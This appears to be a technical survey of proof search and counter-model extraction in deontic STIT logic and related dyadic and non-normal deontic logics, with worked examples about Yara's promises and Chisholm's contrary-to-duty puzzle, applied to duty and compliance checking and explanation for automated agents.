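Phase 3 adds new worlds. For □φ or ⊗_i φ, it adds a witness below the root. If agent i has no ideal world, it adds one below the root. For [i]φ at an unblocked world, it adds a witness. It also adds the missing shared worlds.

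  Call Prove on the result. If the step produced several
  results, return TRUE only if every call returns TRUE.
```

The order of the steps does not affect the answer, because the rules are invertible. Lyon and van Berkel group the steps this way mainly to make the algorithm easier to reason about.

If the answer is TRUE, the record of the search is a proof in the calculus of the previous section, except for a few shortcuts such as moving □φ to the root or copying ⟨i⟩φ along with φ. Lyon and van Berkel prove that these shortcuts don't let the calculus prove anything new. For two of them, however, the argument uses the cut rule, and eliminating the cuts could make the final proof much longer. Since the shortcuts are sound, a proof checker could avoid this by accepting them as extra rules.

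### The termination proof and a gap in it

The termination argument starts from the subformula property. Suppose the input has m subformulas and there are n agents. Each world's list is a subset of the m subformulas, and the world is ideal for some subset of the n agents, so there are at most 2^(m+n) combinations. A path in the generation tree with more than 2^(m+n) worlds below the root must therefore repeat a combination, and so contain a blocked world. In the example, the bound is 2⁹ = 512, but the repetition occurs at the third world below the root.

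Each world also has at most one child for each relevant subformula plus one for each agent. Because its depth and branching are both bounded, the tree is finite. If it has N worlds, the independence rule adds at most Nⁿ shared worlds, one for each combination. Only finitely many formulas and links can be added to finitely many worlds, and every step adds at least one formula or link, so the search must end.

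The weak point is the claim that blocking limits the depth of the tree. As printed, the algorithm can still add children to a blocked world, and it runs forever on the formula that Lyon and van Berkel use to show the need for loop-checking.

In the example, u0 blocks u3, so the rule for [2] does not apply at u3. But the independence rule applies to every ordinary world, blocked or not. For example, it makes a shared world from w and u3, which lies in agent 2's cell at u3. Like every other world, the shared world has [2]q on its list and needs a witness in that cell. Shared worlds never count as blocked, so the algorithm adds the witness as a child of u3. This child is u4, which blocking was supposed to prevent, and the independence rule can then lead to a child of u4 in the same way.

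When agents have at most two choices, the search may still escape through a lucky branch. When there is no limit, a short count rules this out. Suppose the search reached a stable sequent after introducing P witnesses for agent 1 (where p is false) and Q witnesses for agent 2 (where q is false):

1. Each witness for agent 1 opened a new cell for agent 2, and w had already opened one. Agent 2 therefore has at least P + 1 cells.
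2. Independence puts a shared world in each of these cells, and each shared world needs a witness for agent 2 in its cell. So Q is at least P + 1.
3. By the same argument with the agents exchanged, P is at least Q + 1.

No two numbers satisfy both conditions, so the search never reaches a stable sequent. It cannot return TRUE either, because the formula is invalid and the search never puts a formula and its negation on the same list.

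The gap looks easy to repair. The independence rule should apply only to unblocked worlds, and a shared world should count as blocked if any of the worlds it was made from is blocked. The algorithm then adds children only to unblocked worlds, which restores the bound on depth. The rest of the argument works as before if the stability conditions change in the same way.

### Turning a stable sequent into a model

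When the search does reach a stable sequent, a counter-model can be read off from it directly:

1. The worlds of the model are the unblocked worlds of the sequent.
2. Two of these worlds share a cell of agent i if the sequent links them for i. If it links a world to a directly blocked world, link that world to the blocking ancestor instead. Then complete the cells by adding any links that follow.
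3. The ideal worlds are the unblocked worlds marked as ideal.
4. An atomic sentence p is true at a world exactly when ¬p is on that world's list.

The stringency premise of the hospital example shows how this works without any blocking. It amounts to ⊗_1 p → [1]p, which becomes ⊖_1 ¬p ∨ [1]p. With a single agent, independence holds trivially, so we can leave out its rule. The algorithm puts ⊖_1 ¬p and [1]p on the list at w. The existence rule adds an ideal world z, and ⊖_1 ¬p puts ¬p on its list. For [1]p, the algorithm adds a world u, with p on its list, to the cell of w, and then nothing more is missing.

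The model therefore has the cells {w, u} and {z}, only z is ideal, and p is true only at z. At w, the agent ought to see to p but does not. This is the two-world counter-model from the section on higher-order logic, with the bad outcome duplicated. The value of p at w makes no difference, since neither p nor ¬p is on the list there.

The search that stopped at u3 gives a model with the four worlds w, u0, u1 and u2. We can omit the shared worlds because they would fall into the same cells and change nothing. The sequent links u2 to u3 for agent 1. Since u0 blocks u3, the model links u2 to u0 instead, which joins agent 1's two cells into one. Agent 2's cells had already merged, so each agent has just one choice. Neither ¬p nor ¬q is on any list, so p and q are false everywhere and neither agent can guarantee anything about them. One world would have been enough, but the algorithm is not designed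 to find the smallest model.

Lyon and van Berkel prove correctness by showing that every formula on an unblocked world's list is false at that world. They start with atomic sentences and work up to longer formulas. If p is on the list, stability keeps ¬p off it, so step 4 makes p false. If ◇φ is on the list, φ is on every list and therefore false everywhere. If [i]φ is on the list, the cell contains a witness with φ on its list. If an ancestor blocks that witness, the ancestor has the same list and takes the witness's place.

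The algorithm copies ⟨i⟩φ along with φ because step 2 may join cells that were separate in the sequent, and φ then has to be false throughout the larger cell. The blocked world and its ancestor have identical lists, so a copy of ⟨i⟩φ at one is also present at the other, where the algorithm has already used it to add φ to the lists in the adjoining cell. The condition on ideal worlds plays the same role for duties. Without it, step 2 could put an ideal world and a non-ideal one in the same cell, which the closure condition forbids.

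The input formula is on the list at w, so it is false at w, and the model is a counter-model. The published proof overlooks one case. A witness may be *indirectly* blocked, and then it is missing from the model and has no ancestor to replace it. An implementation should accept a witness only if it is unblocked, or directly blocked and the child of an unblocked world. The search still terminates, because each unblocked world still needs at most one child for each formula [i]φ.

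Like a proof, the counter-model is a certificate that anyone can check without trusting the search. A checker only has to confirm that the cells and ideal worlds satisfy the conditions on models, then evaluate the formula at w. Errors in the search could therefore make it run forever or produce a bad certificate, but a careful checker would not accept a wrong answer.

### What was already decidable, and what cannot be

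Lyon and van Berkel conclude from their theorems that the logic is decidable and has the *finite model property*, meaning that every formula that fails in some model also fails in a finite one. They state both results for any number of agents, with or without a limit on choices.

Horty's logic is decidable despite the gap in the printed algorithm, because Murakami had already proved it through finite models in 2004. Belnap, Perloff and Xu had done the same for the logic of choice without duties. But the procedure their results yield alternates between listing proofs from the axioms and listing finite models. Unlike a backward search, it has nothing to guide it towards the formula in question.

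Lyon and van Berkel describe their work as the first to decide these logics with several agents by a terminating proof search. They object that the search Negri and Pavlović published in 2020 can loop on ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, and they conjecture that a modified version of their own loop check would fix it. Negri called the calculus decidable in *Alternative Axiomatization for Logics of Agency in a G3 Calculus* (2021), three years before the objection, and there seems to be no published reply. The dispute concerns the search procedure, since the underlying logic was already known to be decidable. The objection also applies to Lyon and van Berkel's own algorithm as printed.

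To state that Jade and Kai *together* see to it that they pass safely, we would need an operator for what a group guarantees through its members' combined choices. Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that STIT logic with such operators is undecidable in general, so no improvement to the search can make it stop with a correct answer on every formula. They translate a logic known to be undecidable, a product of several copies of S5, into the group logic. They also show that no finite list of axioms captures the group logic.

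### Loop checks for other logics

Termination proofs of this kind have gone wrong before. Lyon (2026), in *Loop-Checking and Counter-Model Extraction for Intuitionistic Tense Logics via Nested Sequents*, reports a known error in an attempt to prove the intuitionistic modal logic IS4 decidable, also by labelled proof search. (An intuitionistic logic does not assume that every statement is either true or false.) In 1986, W. B. Ewald published a proof that the logics Lyon studies, which add operators for past and future, have the finite model property. Colin Stirling later found a mistake in it, and Lyon knows of no correction before the 2026 paper.

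Lyon's new procedure proves the property for six of these logics. Some of the rules are not invertible, a difficulty that does not arise for deontic STIT logic, so a single failed branch shows only that one series of steps failed. The procedure therefore builds a *computation tree* that represents all possible derivations at once, and extracts either a proof or a finite counter-model from it.

The loop check can also compare whole sequents along a branch, rather than the lists of two worlds. Lyon does this by looking for a homomorphism, a map from one sequent to the other that preserves structure. This might offer another way to handle independence, because comparing whole sequents would include the links between worlds. But Lyon's sequents are trees, whereas shared worlds give STIT sequents a more complex shape, so adapting the method would take more than a change of notation.

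For Gödel–Löb logic, in which □φ can mean that φ is provable in arithmetic, *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) breaks the search into separate lines of worlds. If the search fails, the procedure joins the failed lines into a tree and reads the counter-model from it. In the worked example, two lines that share a first world combine into a three-world model. Handling one line at a time keeps the sequents small but relies on the worlds forming a tree.

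### No working program yet

Lyon and van Berkel did not implement Prove. They list writing and evaluating theorem provers based on it, and shortening the proofs it finds, as future work. No implementation of the deontic STIT algorithm appears to have been published since, so there are no running times to compare with those for Isabelle or Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker. The published examples can be worked through by hand.

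Anyone who writes such a program will have to decide how the independence rule should treat blocked worlds. The formula ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, with no limit on choices, would be a good first test.

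## Finding duties, testing compliance and explaining the answer

Lyon and van Berkel designed their search for three practical tasks and work through each by hand. All three start from a *knowledge base*, a finite list of duties and facts about an agent's situation. In duty checking, the agent wants to know whether it has some further duty. In compliance checking, it wants to know whether a choice it is considering would breach one. In joint fulfilment checking, it wants to know whether it can meet all its duties at once. If K stands for everything in the knowledge base joined into one formula, each task comes down to testing a formula for validity:

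| Task | Formula to test | What a proof means | What a counter-model means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty checking | K → ⊗_i φ | agent i has the duty | K does not impose the duty |
| Compliance checking | K → ⊗_i ¬φ | making φ true breaches a duty | K does not forbid φ |
| Joint fulfilment checking | K → (p ∧ ¬p) | the duties and facts clash | K leaves room to meet every duty |

### Must Yara walk?

Yara has borrowed a hammer from Kai to repair a leaking shed and has promised to return it before noon. Kai lives round the corner, so if Yara walks, she will certainly be on time. Does she therefore have a duty to walk? The knowledge base has four entries:

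- ⊗_y on-time: Yara ought to arrive before noon.
- ◇[y]¬on-time: she can choose to be late.
- ◇[y]walk: she can choose to walk.
- □(walk → on-time): if she walks, she arrives before noon.

These facts also imply that Yara can be on time, because ought implies can, and that she can choose not to walk, because any choice that makes her late is a choice not to walk.

The search for a proof of K → ⊗_y walk fails and yields a counter-model with four worlds, each of which is a choice cell of its own:

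| World | Yara is on time | Yara walks | Ideal for Yara |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | no | no | no |
| u | no | no | no |
| v | yes | yes | no |
| z | yes | no | yes |

Yara is on time at z, the only ideal world, so she ought to be on time. She can choose u and be late, or choose v and walk. She walks only at v, where she is on time, so the last entry is also true. But she does not walk at z, so she has no duty to walk.

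Lyon and van Berkel's values differ from this table at w, where they have Yara arriving on time. By their extraction rule she is late there, because the negation of on-time is not on the list at w. The difference doesn't matter, because Yara doesn't walk at w, so the last entry holds there either way, and the other three entries get their truth values from u, v and z. If she is late at w, as the rule says, then w duplicates u and three worlds are enough. A counter-model can't have fewer, since it needs one world where Yara walks, one where she is late, and one where she is on time without walking.

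Lyon and van Berkel explain the answer by pointing to z, where Yara keeps her promise some other way, perhaps by bus. The rest of the model is a less reliable guide to her situation. In this model, Yara has a duty *not* to walk because z is the only ideal world, although nothing in the story forbids walking. Marking v as ideal too would remove this accidental duty, and the model would still refute the duty to walk. The search marks worlds as ideal only when a rule requires it, so such accidents are likely.

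### When walking is the only way

Now suppose that Yara has no other way of getting there in time, so that □(on-time → walk) is true. Lyon and van Berkel show that she then does have a duty to walk. The proof needs only this fact and the duty to be on time. Without implications, the formula is ⊖_y ¬on-time ∨ ◇(on-time ∧ ¬walk) ∨ ⊗_y walk, and a backward search can prove it as follows:

1. The rule for ∨ puts the three parts on the list at w.
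2. The rule for ⊗_y adds a new ideal world u, with walk on its list.
3. The rule for ◇, trying u, adds on-time ∧ ¬walk to the list at u.
4. The rule for ∧ splits the proof. One branch has ¬walk at u, where walk is already on the list, so it closes.
5. The other branch has on-time at u. Since u is ideal, the rule for ⊖_y adds ¬on-time there, and this branch closes too.

Yara is on time in every ideal world, and she can only be on time by walking, so she walks in every ideal world.

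The same proof works for anything else that inevitably accompanies being on time, so the logic does not distinguish the means to an end from its side effects. For example, if the path is muddy and being on time always ruins Yara's shoes, the logic implies that she ought to see to it that her shoes are ruined.

### Consistency is the wrong test for compliance

Lyon and van Berkel reject consistency with the knowledge base as a test of whether a choice complies with it, because a breach is consistent with the duty it breaches. For example, there is no contradiction in saying that Jade ought to ride on the left but rides on the right. Almost any breach would therefore pass the test.

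They instead test whether an action complies by checking for a duty not to do it. Suppose Yara is considering driving, and the knowledge base K contains her duty to be on time and the facts that she can walk and that she can drive. If K → ⊗_y ¬drive is valid, K implies that Yara has a duty not to drive, so driving would breach it. The formula isn't valid, because it has a counter-model with two worlds. In the first, the only ideal one, Yara drives and is on time. In the second, she walks. Every entry in K is true in this model, but Yara has no duty not to drive, so driving complies.

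The test needs a small correction for outcomes that are not entirely up to the agent. Lyon and van Berkel test for the duty ⊗_y ¬drive, but the choice under consideration is [y]drive, so the test should be for ⊗_y ¬[y]drive. Both tests give the same result here because Yara alone decides whether she drives. They would give different results for a car whose only duty is not to *ensure* a collision, ⊗_i ¬[i]hit. An ideal choice may leave a collision possible, so ⊗_i ¬hit does not follow from this duty, and the published test would approve a choice that guarantees a collision. Testing for ⊗_i ¬[i]hit detects the violation.

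A program should also test a whole plan rather than its parts. If Yara ought to phone Kai or write to him, not phoning and not writing each pass the test separately, but doing neither breaches the duty.

### The fact that nobody entered

Lyon and van Berkel say that driving "clearly" complies because it is syntactically independent of the duty to be on time, meaning that no entry connects the two. But an entry may also be missing because somebody forgot it. Suppose the road to Kai's house is closed to cars until the afternoon, so that □(drive → ¬on-time) is true. With this entry, replacing walk with ¬drive turns the proof of the duty to walk into a proof of a duty not to drive. If the entry is left out, driving still passes the compliance test.

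A proof that driving breaches a duty remains a proof however many facts we add to K. A counter-model shows only that K as it stands doesn't forbid driving, and a single new fact can overturn that. This is awkward for a safety check, because the agent goes ahead when it finds a counter-model. If K were empty, every possible choice would pass.

*Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) uses the same convention to link deontic logic to formal argumentation, the study of how arguments attack and defend one another. Under this convention, the opposite of φ is permitted whenever φ is not provable.

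Bringsjord and colleagues instead wanted robots to act only on a proof that the action is permissible. In Horty's logic, this rule would stop Yara from doing anything she is not obliged to do, unless the overseers entered explicit permissions. Suppose K contains only duties and non-deontic facts, and does not oblige her to drive. Then K has a model with an ideal cell in which she does not always drive. If we make this the only ideal cell, all the duties in K still hold, but no ideal choice guarantees driving. K therefore proves that Yara may choose to drive only if it also proves that she must.

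A compromise would be to require a proof that some available choice includes driving *and* fulfils every duty in K, here ◇([y]drive ∧ [y]on-time). In the original story, walking passes because Yara can walk and walking gets her there on time. Driving fails until somebody enters a fact about the journey by car. A missing fact would then lead to a refusal, though a missing duty could still allow a bad choice. The user would also have to enter many more facts, since Yara would have to prove that she could drive and still keep every unrelated promise.

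Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, distinguish the best decision according to the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the actual facts. If Yara doesn't know about the closed road, driving may be the best choice by her own beliefs and still break her promise. Each norm has a weight, and the agent minimises the total weight of its violations, so it can choose the lesser evil when full compliance is impossible. They identify conditions of "locality and truthfulness" under which the two kinds of best decision coincide. The problem then reduces efficiently to weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard optimisation problem with good solvers. To keep the logic simple, they restrict its language, so it cannot express a duty to do one thing *or* another.

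### Two promises before noon

Yara has also promised Lisa to pick up a package. The post office closes at noon, and if Yara goes there, she will not be able to return the hammer in time. The knowledge base now contains ⊗_y on-time, ⊗_y package and □([y]package → ¬[y]on-time), together with four entries stating that she can do or omit each errand. Lyon and van Berkel derive a contradiction from it. In words, the derivation runs as follows:

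1. Some world v is ideal for Yara.
2. Every world in her choice cell at v is then ideal too.
3. She is on time and has the package in every ideal world, and therefore throughout this cell.
4. At v, she therefore sees to it that she is on time and sees to it that she has the package.
5. The fact about the post office rules this out.

Steps 1 and 2 use the existence and closure conditions, and the proof does not need the four entries about what Yara can do.

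This result means that the entries cannot all be true. Either one of the promises does not create a duty here, or the post office is open for longer than Yara thinks. Yara cannot have two duties and be forced to break one of them, because Horty's logic excludes conflicts of duty. The proof narrows the fault down to three entries but gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

An inconsistent knowledge base implies every possible duty, and no choice would comply with them all, so it is useless for the other two tasks until someone repairs it. Lyon and van Berkel assume consistency for those tasks and describe joint fulfilment last, but a program ought to check it first.

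If the post office stayed open all day, the search would return a model of the knowledge base instead of a contradiction. An ideal cell of that model describes a choice that meets both duties, and Yara could use it as a plan. The plan could still fail if the list of facts left something out, such as a long queue at the post office.

### Do proofs and counter-models explain anything?

Lyon and van Berkel call their certificates explanations, based on two definitions from AI research. A *justification* states the reasoning behind each step of an inference, as a proof does. A system is *interpretable* if people can understand its operations, either directly or through an explanation it produces, and people can inspect a proof or a small model.

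They note in a footnote that ethicists use the words differently. In ethics, an explanation gives reasons why something happened, while a justification gives reasons why it was good that it happened. The proof that Yara must walk is not a justification in the ethical sense, because it derives her duty to walk from her duty to be on time, which is just an entry in the knowledge base. She has to be on time because she promised, but the promise appears only in the English story.

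They also concede that their explanations are for experts. An informal argument with gaps may explain more to a layperson than a complete formal proof. The method may also be too slow for real-time decisions, such as those a car makes in traffic, so it is better suited to review before or after the event.

*Dyadic obligations* (2024) makes a similar case for Åqvist's system E, the logic of conditional obligation that Benzmüller and colleagues embedded in Isabelle. It describes a calculus whose proofs show which hypotheses an obligation depends on. Counter-models in system E need only be polynomial in the size of the formula.

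The STIT proofs can be longer than necessary. Lyon and van Berkel acknowledge that the search may miss shorter proofs, and both of their printed proofs about Yara's duties close four branches where two would do. This happens because each proof first tries the ◇-formula at the starting world w, although nothing at w matters to the argument. The algorithm always deals with existing worlds before it adds a new one, so every fact of the form □(φ → ψ) can double the number of branches. Ten such facts about unrelated matters would produce 1,024 branches at w, each repeating the same short argument. A program could remove most of this repetition afterwards. If the proof of one branch never uses the formula that a split added, that proof is enough by itself and the other branch can be deleted.

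### Leaving out what is irrelevant

Irrelevant premises can also clutter an explanation. Suppose the knowledge base states both that walking gets Yara there on time and that nothing else does. Only the second fact helps explain her duty to walk. Lyon and van Berkel suggest adding relevance conditions to the calculus to exclude the first.

Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent (2025), in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, make relevance part of the definition of an explanation. They illustrate this with three traffic rules: drivers must have their lights on in poor visibility caused by bad weather, they must have their lights on in darkness, and they must pay a toll on Austrian federal highways. The first two rules together explain why drivers must have their lights on in bad weather or darkness, and the explanation excludes the toll rule because it is irrelevant. Explaining a breach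 of this combined duty requires adding the facts that the weather is bad and the lights are off. A duty may have several minimal explanations, and the complete explanation joins them with "or".

Their definition of minimality, read literally, has a flaw. A set of entries is not minimal if a different set follows from it and still implies the conclusion. Suppose Yara's knowledge base also contains the statement that she can be on time, as it does in Lyon and van Berkel's first version. This follows from her duty to be on time, so adding it to the explanation of why she must walk gives a different but logically equivalent set. Each set then disqualifies the other, and her duty to walk has no minimal explanation. The usual definition avoids this problem by requiring that no entry can be removed without losing the conclusion.

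A program can find a minimal set in this usual sense by removing one entry at a time and searching again. If the duty still follows, the entry stays out. With the four original entries and the fact that only walking will do, five searches reduce Yara's knowledge base to the two entries needed to derive the duty. Failed searches must end for this to work, so the program needs a terminating procedure like the one Lyon and van Berkel set out to provide.

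Ciabattoni and colleagues think that a counter-model is often the best explanation of why a duty does not hold, and sometimes the only one. They see the lack of counter-models as a disadvantage of theories that explain norms through arguments alone.

### Answering "why this, despite that?"

People are more likely to ask why they must do one thing when another rule seems to require the opposite, and seldom ask for the whole derivation of a duty. Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, uses formal argumentation to answer such questions, and van Berkel and Straßer (2024), in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue*, develop this approach into a conversation between a robot and a person. They use the form of input/output logic that can set norms aside in a given situation.

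The robot gives an order, and the person asks, "Why φ, despite ψ?" The explanation succeeds if four conditions hold:

- The robot has an argument for φ and can answer every objection to it.
- The person has an argument for ψ that is incompatible with the robot's argument.
- The robot can defeat the argument for ψ and defend its reply.
- Everything the robot has argued is compatible.

In one worked example, Billie ought to go and help the neighbours. Billie ought to tell them about coming if going, and ought not to tell them if not going. Billie stays at home and asks a robot why it is wrong to tell the neighbours "I'm coming" when there seems to be a duty to do so. The robot cites the norm that applies when Billie does not go. Billie objects that the duty to help, together with the norm that applies when Billie goes, creates a duty to tell them. The robot replies that the duty to help no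 longer applies because Billie is not going, and Billie has no further objection.

With this approach, the robot and the person can discuss conflicts that the joint fulfilment check only rejects, but the discussion does not always settle them. Van Berkel and Straßer have two versions of the rules. In the credulous version the person may not repeat an objection within a line of argument, and in the sceptical version the robot may not repeat a reply. Suppose the robot tells Yara to return the hammer, and Yara objects that the promise to Lisa rules this out. The robot replies that the promise to Kai rules out the errand for Lisa. Under the credulous rules, Yara cannot repeat her objection and the robot wins. It would have won in the same way if it had told her to fetch the package, so these rules let it successfully explain whichever promise it favours. Under the sceptical rules, Yara repeats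 her objection, the robot has no new reply, and it can defend neither order.

Van Berkel and Straßer list "cognitive adequacy" among the open challenges. A good explainer finds out what the other person hasn't understood and responds to that, which requires some model of the person's mind.

### What people make of formal explanations

No published study appears to have tested whether people understand proofs or counter-models in deontic STIT logic. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of formal reasoning, and most of it concerns what people prefer.

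*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at the engineering company Bosch, compared a model checker's raw output with a version that explains the counterexample. Of 13 participants, six said the explained version definitely made inconsistencies easier to understand, and five said it probably did. This suggests that a program should translate a counter-model like Yara's into words, even for engineers.

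Shorter proofs may not always be easier to follow. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports a small study of proofs in description logic. When participants compared two proofs of different kinds, 60% found one easier, 10% preferred the other, and 30% saw no difference. They also disagreed about whether a large proof with simple steps is easier than a small proof with complicated ones. The study concludes that the best way to generate a proof is often a matter of taste, so there is reason to offer several versions.

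Readers' opinions of an explanation do not show whether they understood it. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) uses a more demanding design to compare interactive proofs, which readers can try on their own inputs, with a written proof and a chatbot. Participants use both tools, answer detailed questions about each theorem from memory, and put the shuffled steps of a proof back in order. Fifteen of them had completed an introductory course on proofs, so they too were closer to Lyon and van Berkel's experts than to the general public. Researchers could test understanding of Yara's counter-model in a similar way by asking readers whether she is free to walk, since anyone who took the model as a full description of her situation would answer no.

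## Duties that are conditional, violated or open to exceptions

Yara's duties apply whatever else is the case. Many norms apply only under a condition, and sometimes the condition is that somebody has already broken another norm. Billie's norms about the neighbours are the standard example. They come from a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. The third of them is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which takes effect when Billie breaches the first. With Horty's ought, we might write:

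1. ⊗_b go: Billie ought to go and help the neighbours.
2. ⊗_b(go → tell): Billie ought to see to it that, if going, Billie tells them so.
3. ¬go → ⊗_b ¬tell: if Billie does not go, Billie ought not to tell them.
4. ¬go: Billie stays at home.

Duties combine by ordinary inference, so lines 1 and 2 imply ⊗_b tell, while lines 3 and 4 imply ⊗_b ¬tell. An agent cannot have both duties in this logic, so any formula follows from the four lines, even though the four English sentences are consistent.

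Changing the form of the conditionals does not help. If line 3 becomes ⊗_b(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from line 1, but so would the same formula with "Billie burns the house down" in place of ¬tell. If line 2 becomes go → ⊗_b tell, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* uses similar failures of standard deontic logic in a classroom exercise to show students why logicians looked for a better one.

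The inference from lines 3 and 4 to ⊗_b ¬tell is the faulty step. The operator ⊗_b depends only on ideal worlds, and Billie goes in all of those, whereas the English norm is about the best worlds in which Billie does not go. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) makes the same diagnosis using a rule against keeping dogs and a rule that anyone who has a dog must have a fence. A dog behind a fence is better than a dog without one, but neither situation is ideal, so dividing worlds into ideal and non-ideal does not distinguish them.

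The problem is worse in STIT logic, because an agent's duties are the same at every world of a moment. Suppose line 3 is settled and Billie merely *can* stay at home. Then ⊗_b ¬tell is true at some world of the moment, and therefore at all of them. The contradiction with lines 1 and 2 arises even if Billie goes.

If Billie first decides whether to go and only later whether to phone, the clashing duties can belong to different moments. But some versions of the puzzle have no order in time. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, repeat one about dogs: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning sign; if there are dogs, there ought to be a sign; and there are dogs. Horty's conditional ought compares second-best outcomes. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker supports this conditional ought, but Lyon and van Berkel's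 proof search does not cover it.

### A rule and its exception

In another old example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. If these norms are written as ⊗_i ¬fingers and asparagus → ⊗_i fingers, they contradict each other whenever asparagus is served.

The mistake here is in the first formula, which has no condition and so applies at every meal, including those for which the second norm makes an exception. When the asparagus arrives, the duty not to use your fingers lapses, so using them is not wrong. Billie's case is different because the duty to go still stands when Billie stays at home, and Billie has breached it. A formal treatment should avoid the contradiction in both cases and also distinguish a lapsed duty from a breached one, which turns out to be harder.

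### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic replaces the one-place ought with a two-place one, ○(φ/ψ), which means that φ is obligatory given ψ. In Åqvist's system E, some worlds are better than others. A best ψ-world is a world where ψ is true, such that ψ is false at every better world. The formula ○(φ/ψ) is true when φ is true at all the best ψ-worlds. An unconditional duty is written ○(φ/⊤), where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true.

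A ranking of four worlds makes all of Billie's norms true:

| World | Billie goes | Billie tells them | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | first |
| w2 | no | no | second |
| w3 | yes | no | last |
| w4 | no | yes | last |

Billie goes in the best world overall, tells the neighbours in the best world where Billie goes, and does not tell them in the best world where Billie stays at home. The three norms ○(go/⊤), ○(tell/go) and ○(¬tell/¬go) are therefore true in every world, including w2, where Billie stays at home.

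In exchange, system E loses *factual detachment*, the step from ○(φ/ψ) and ψ to an unconditional duty to φ. At w2, Billie has not gone and ○(¬tell/¬go) is true, but the unconditional duty is still ○(tell/⊤). A robot in Billie's position would have to look up its duties *given that it is not going*. If it looked up only its unconditional duties, it would announce a visit it was not going to make.

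System E also blocks the step from ○(φ/ψ) to ○(φ/ψ ∧ χ), so the two norms about fingers no longer contradict each other. But together they have the odd consequence that nobody ought to be served asparagus, ○(¬asparagus/⊤). If a best world overall contained asparagus, it would also be a best asparagus-world, so people would use their fingers there, which the general rule excludes. No best world therefore contains asparagus, and the exception becomes a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Dyadic obligations*, by Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, claims only a "minimal account of exceptions" for system E and agrees that a better one would also rank worlds by how *normal* they are.

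The proof search uses *hypersequents*, which are several sequents side by side. Each sequent describes one world, with formulas that are true there on its left and formulas that are false there on its right. For every norm ○(φ/ψ) and every world, the search tries three possibilities: ψ is false at that world, there is a better world where ψ is true, or φ is true at that world.

James Forrester's "gentle murder" puzzle makes a short example. You ought not to kill, if you kill you ought to kill gently, killing gently is killing, and you kill. The search looks for a contradiction as follows:

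1. It starts with a world 1 where you kill.
2. For ○(gently/kill), it tries the possibility that you kill gently there.
3. For ○(¬kill/⊤), two of the three possibilities fail, since ⊤ cannot be false and you do kill. World 1 must therefore have a better world above it, and the search adds world 2.
4. At world 2, it makes "you kill" false. Nothing is then missing.

The result is a model with two worlds, where you kill gently in the worse one and do not kill in the better one. All four sentences are true at world 1, so they are consistent. A second search shows that the last three sentences do not imply a duty to kill. In its counter-model, neither world is better than the other, and you do not kill in one of them.

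The search skips any rule whose effect is already present. This keeps the number of worlds to the order of n² for a formula of length n, so the search ends without the blocking that deontic STIT logic needs. Validity is in co-NP, so it is no harder to decide than in classical propositional logic, although the number of branches can still grow exponentially. Ciabattoni and colleagues give a decision procedure but report no implementation. Readers can run examples with the LogiKEy embedding of system E in Isabelle.

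The counter-models may need interpretation. System E puts no conditions on the ranking, so a world can count as better than itself. A model whose only world is better than itself has no best world, so both ○(p/⊤) and ○(¬p/⊤) are true in it. This model correctly refutes the claim that duties never conflict, but it would puzzle an overseer who took "better" literally.

### Letting duties conflict

Another way out is to weaken the laws by which duties combine. Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues (2020), in *Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics*, study a family of logics in which each such law is optional. With Oφ for "it is obligatory that φ", the main options are:

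| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| M: O(φ ∧ ψ) → Oφ | A duty to do both is a duty to do each |
| C: (Oφ ∧ Oψ) → O(φ ∧ ψ) | Separate duties add up to a joint one |
| P: ¬O⊥ | Nothing impossible is obligatory |
| D: ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ) | No duty directly contradicts another |

Leaving out M blocks Ross's paradox about the letter, and leaving out C allows some conflicts between duties. Dalmonte and colleagues take an example from Sven Ove Hansson: I have to keep my phone on for an urgent call, I have to attend my child's school play, and I must not do both. Any two of these duties are compatible, but all three are not. Without C, even a logic with both P and D accepts all three. A designer who wants to reject such triples can add a rule that does so, and similar rules exist for larger groups.

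Billie's case has the same structure. The duties to go, to tell if going, and not to tell are compatible in pairs but not all together. Chisholm's four sentences are therefore consistent in a logic without C, even if it contains D. This is because the logic doesn't allow the inference from "Billie ought to go" and "Billie ought to tell them if going" to "Billie ought to tell them", although that inference is reasonable for someone who intends to comply.

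The asparagus norms contradict each other directly, so axiom D must be dropped as well. Both duties then hold, and no absurd conclusions follow, but the correct conclusion, that you may use your fingers, doesn't follow either.

To test whether one obligation Oψ implies another, Oφ, the search opens new worlds and looks for one where ψ is true and φ false or, if the logic lacks M, the reverse. It skips steps that would only repeat what an existing world already contains. If the search fails, the worlds it has listed directly yield a counter-model, which attaches to each world a list of the obligations in force there and doesn't rank the worlds. A failed search often leaves open whether ψ is true at some worlds, so the model records each obligation as two sets, the worlds where its content certainly holds and those where it certainly fails.

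For the logics without C, the procedure runs in co-NP, which is optimal, and the counter-models have polynomial size. With C, any subset of the duties can form a joint duty, so with twenty duties the search may have to record about a million subsets. Dalmonte and colleagues describe a version that stays within polynomial space, the known bound for these logics, but a single failed search in that version no longer yields a counter-model. Optimal complexity and counter-models from a single failed search are therefore available together only in the logics where duties do not combine into joint duties, which are also the logics where conflicts do no harm. They give the algorithm in pseudocode.

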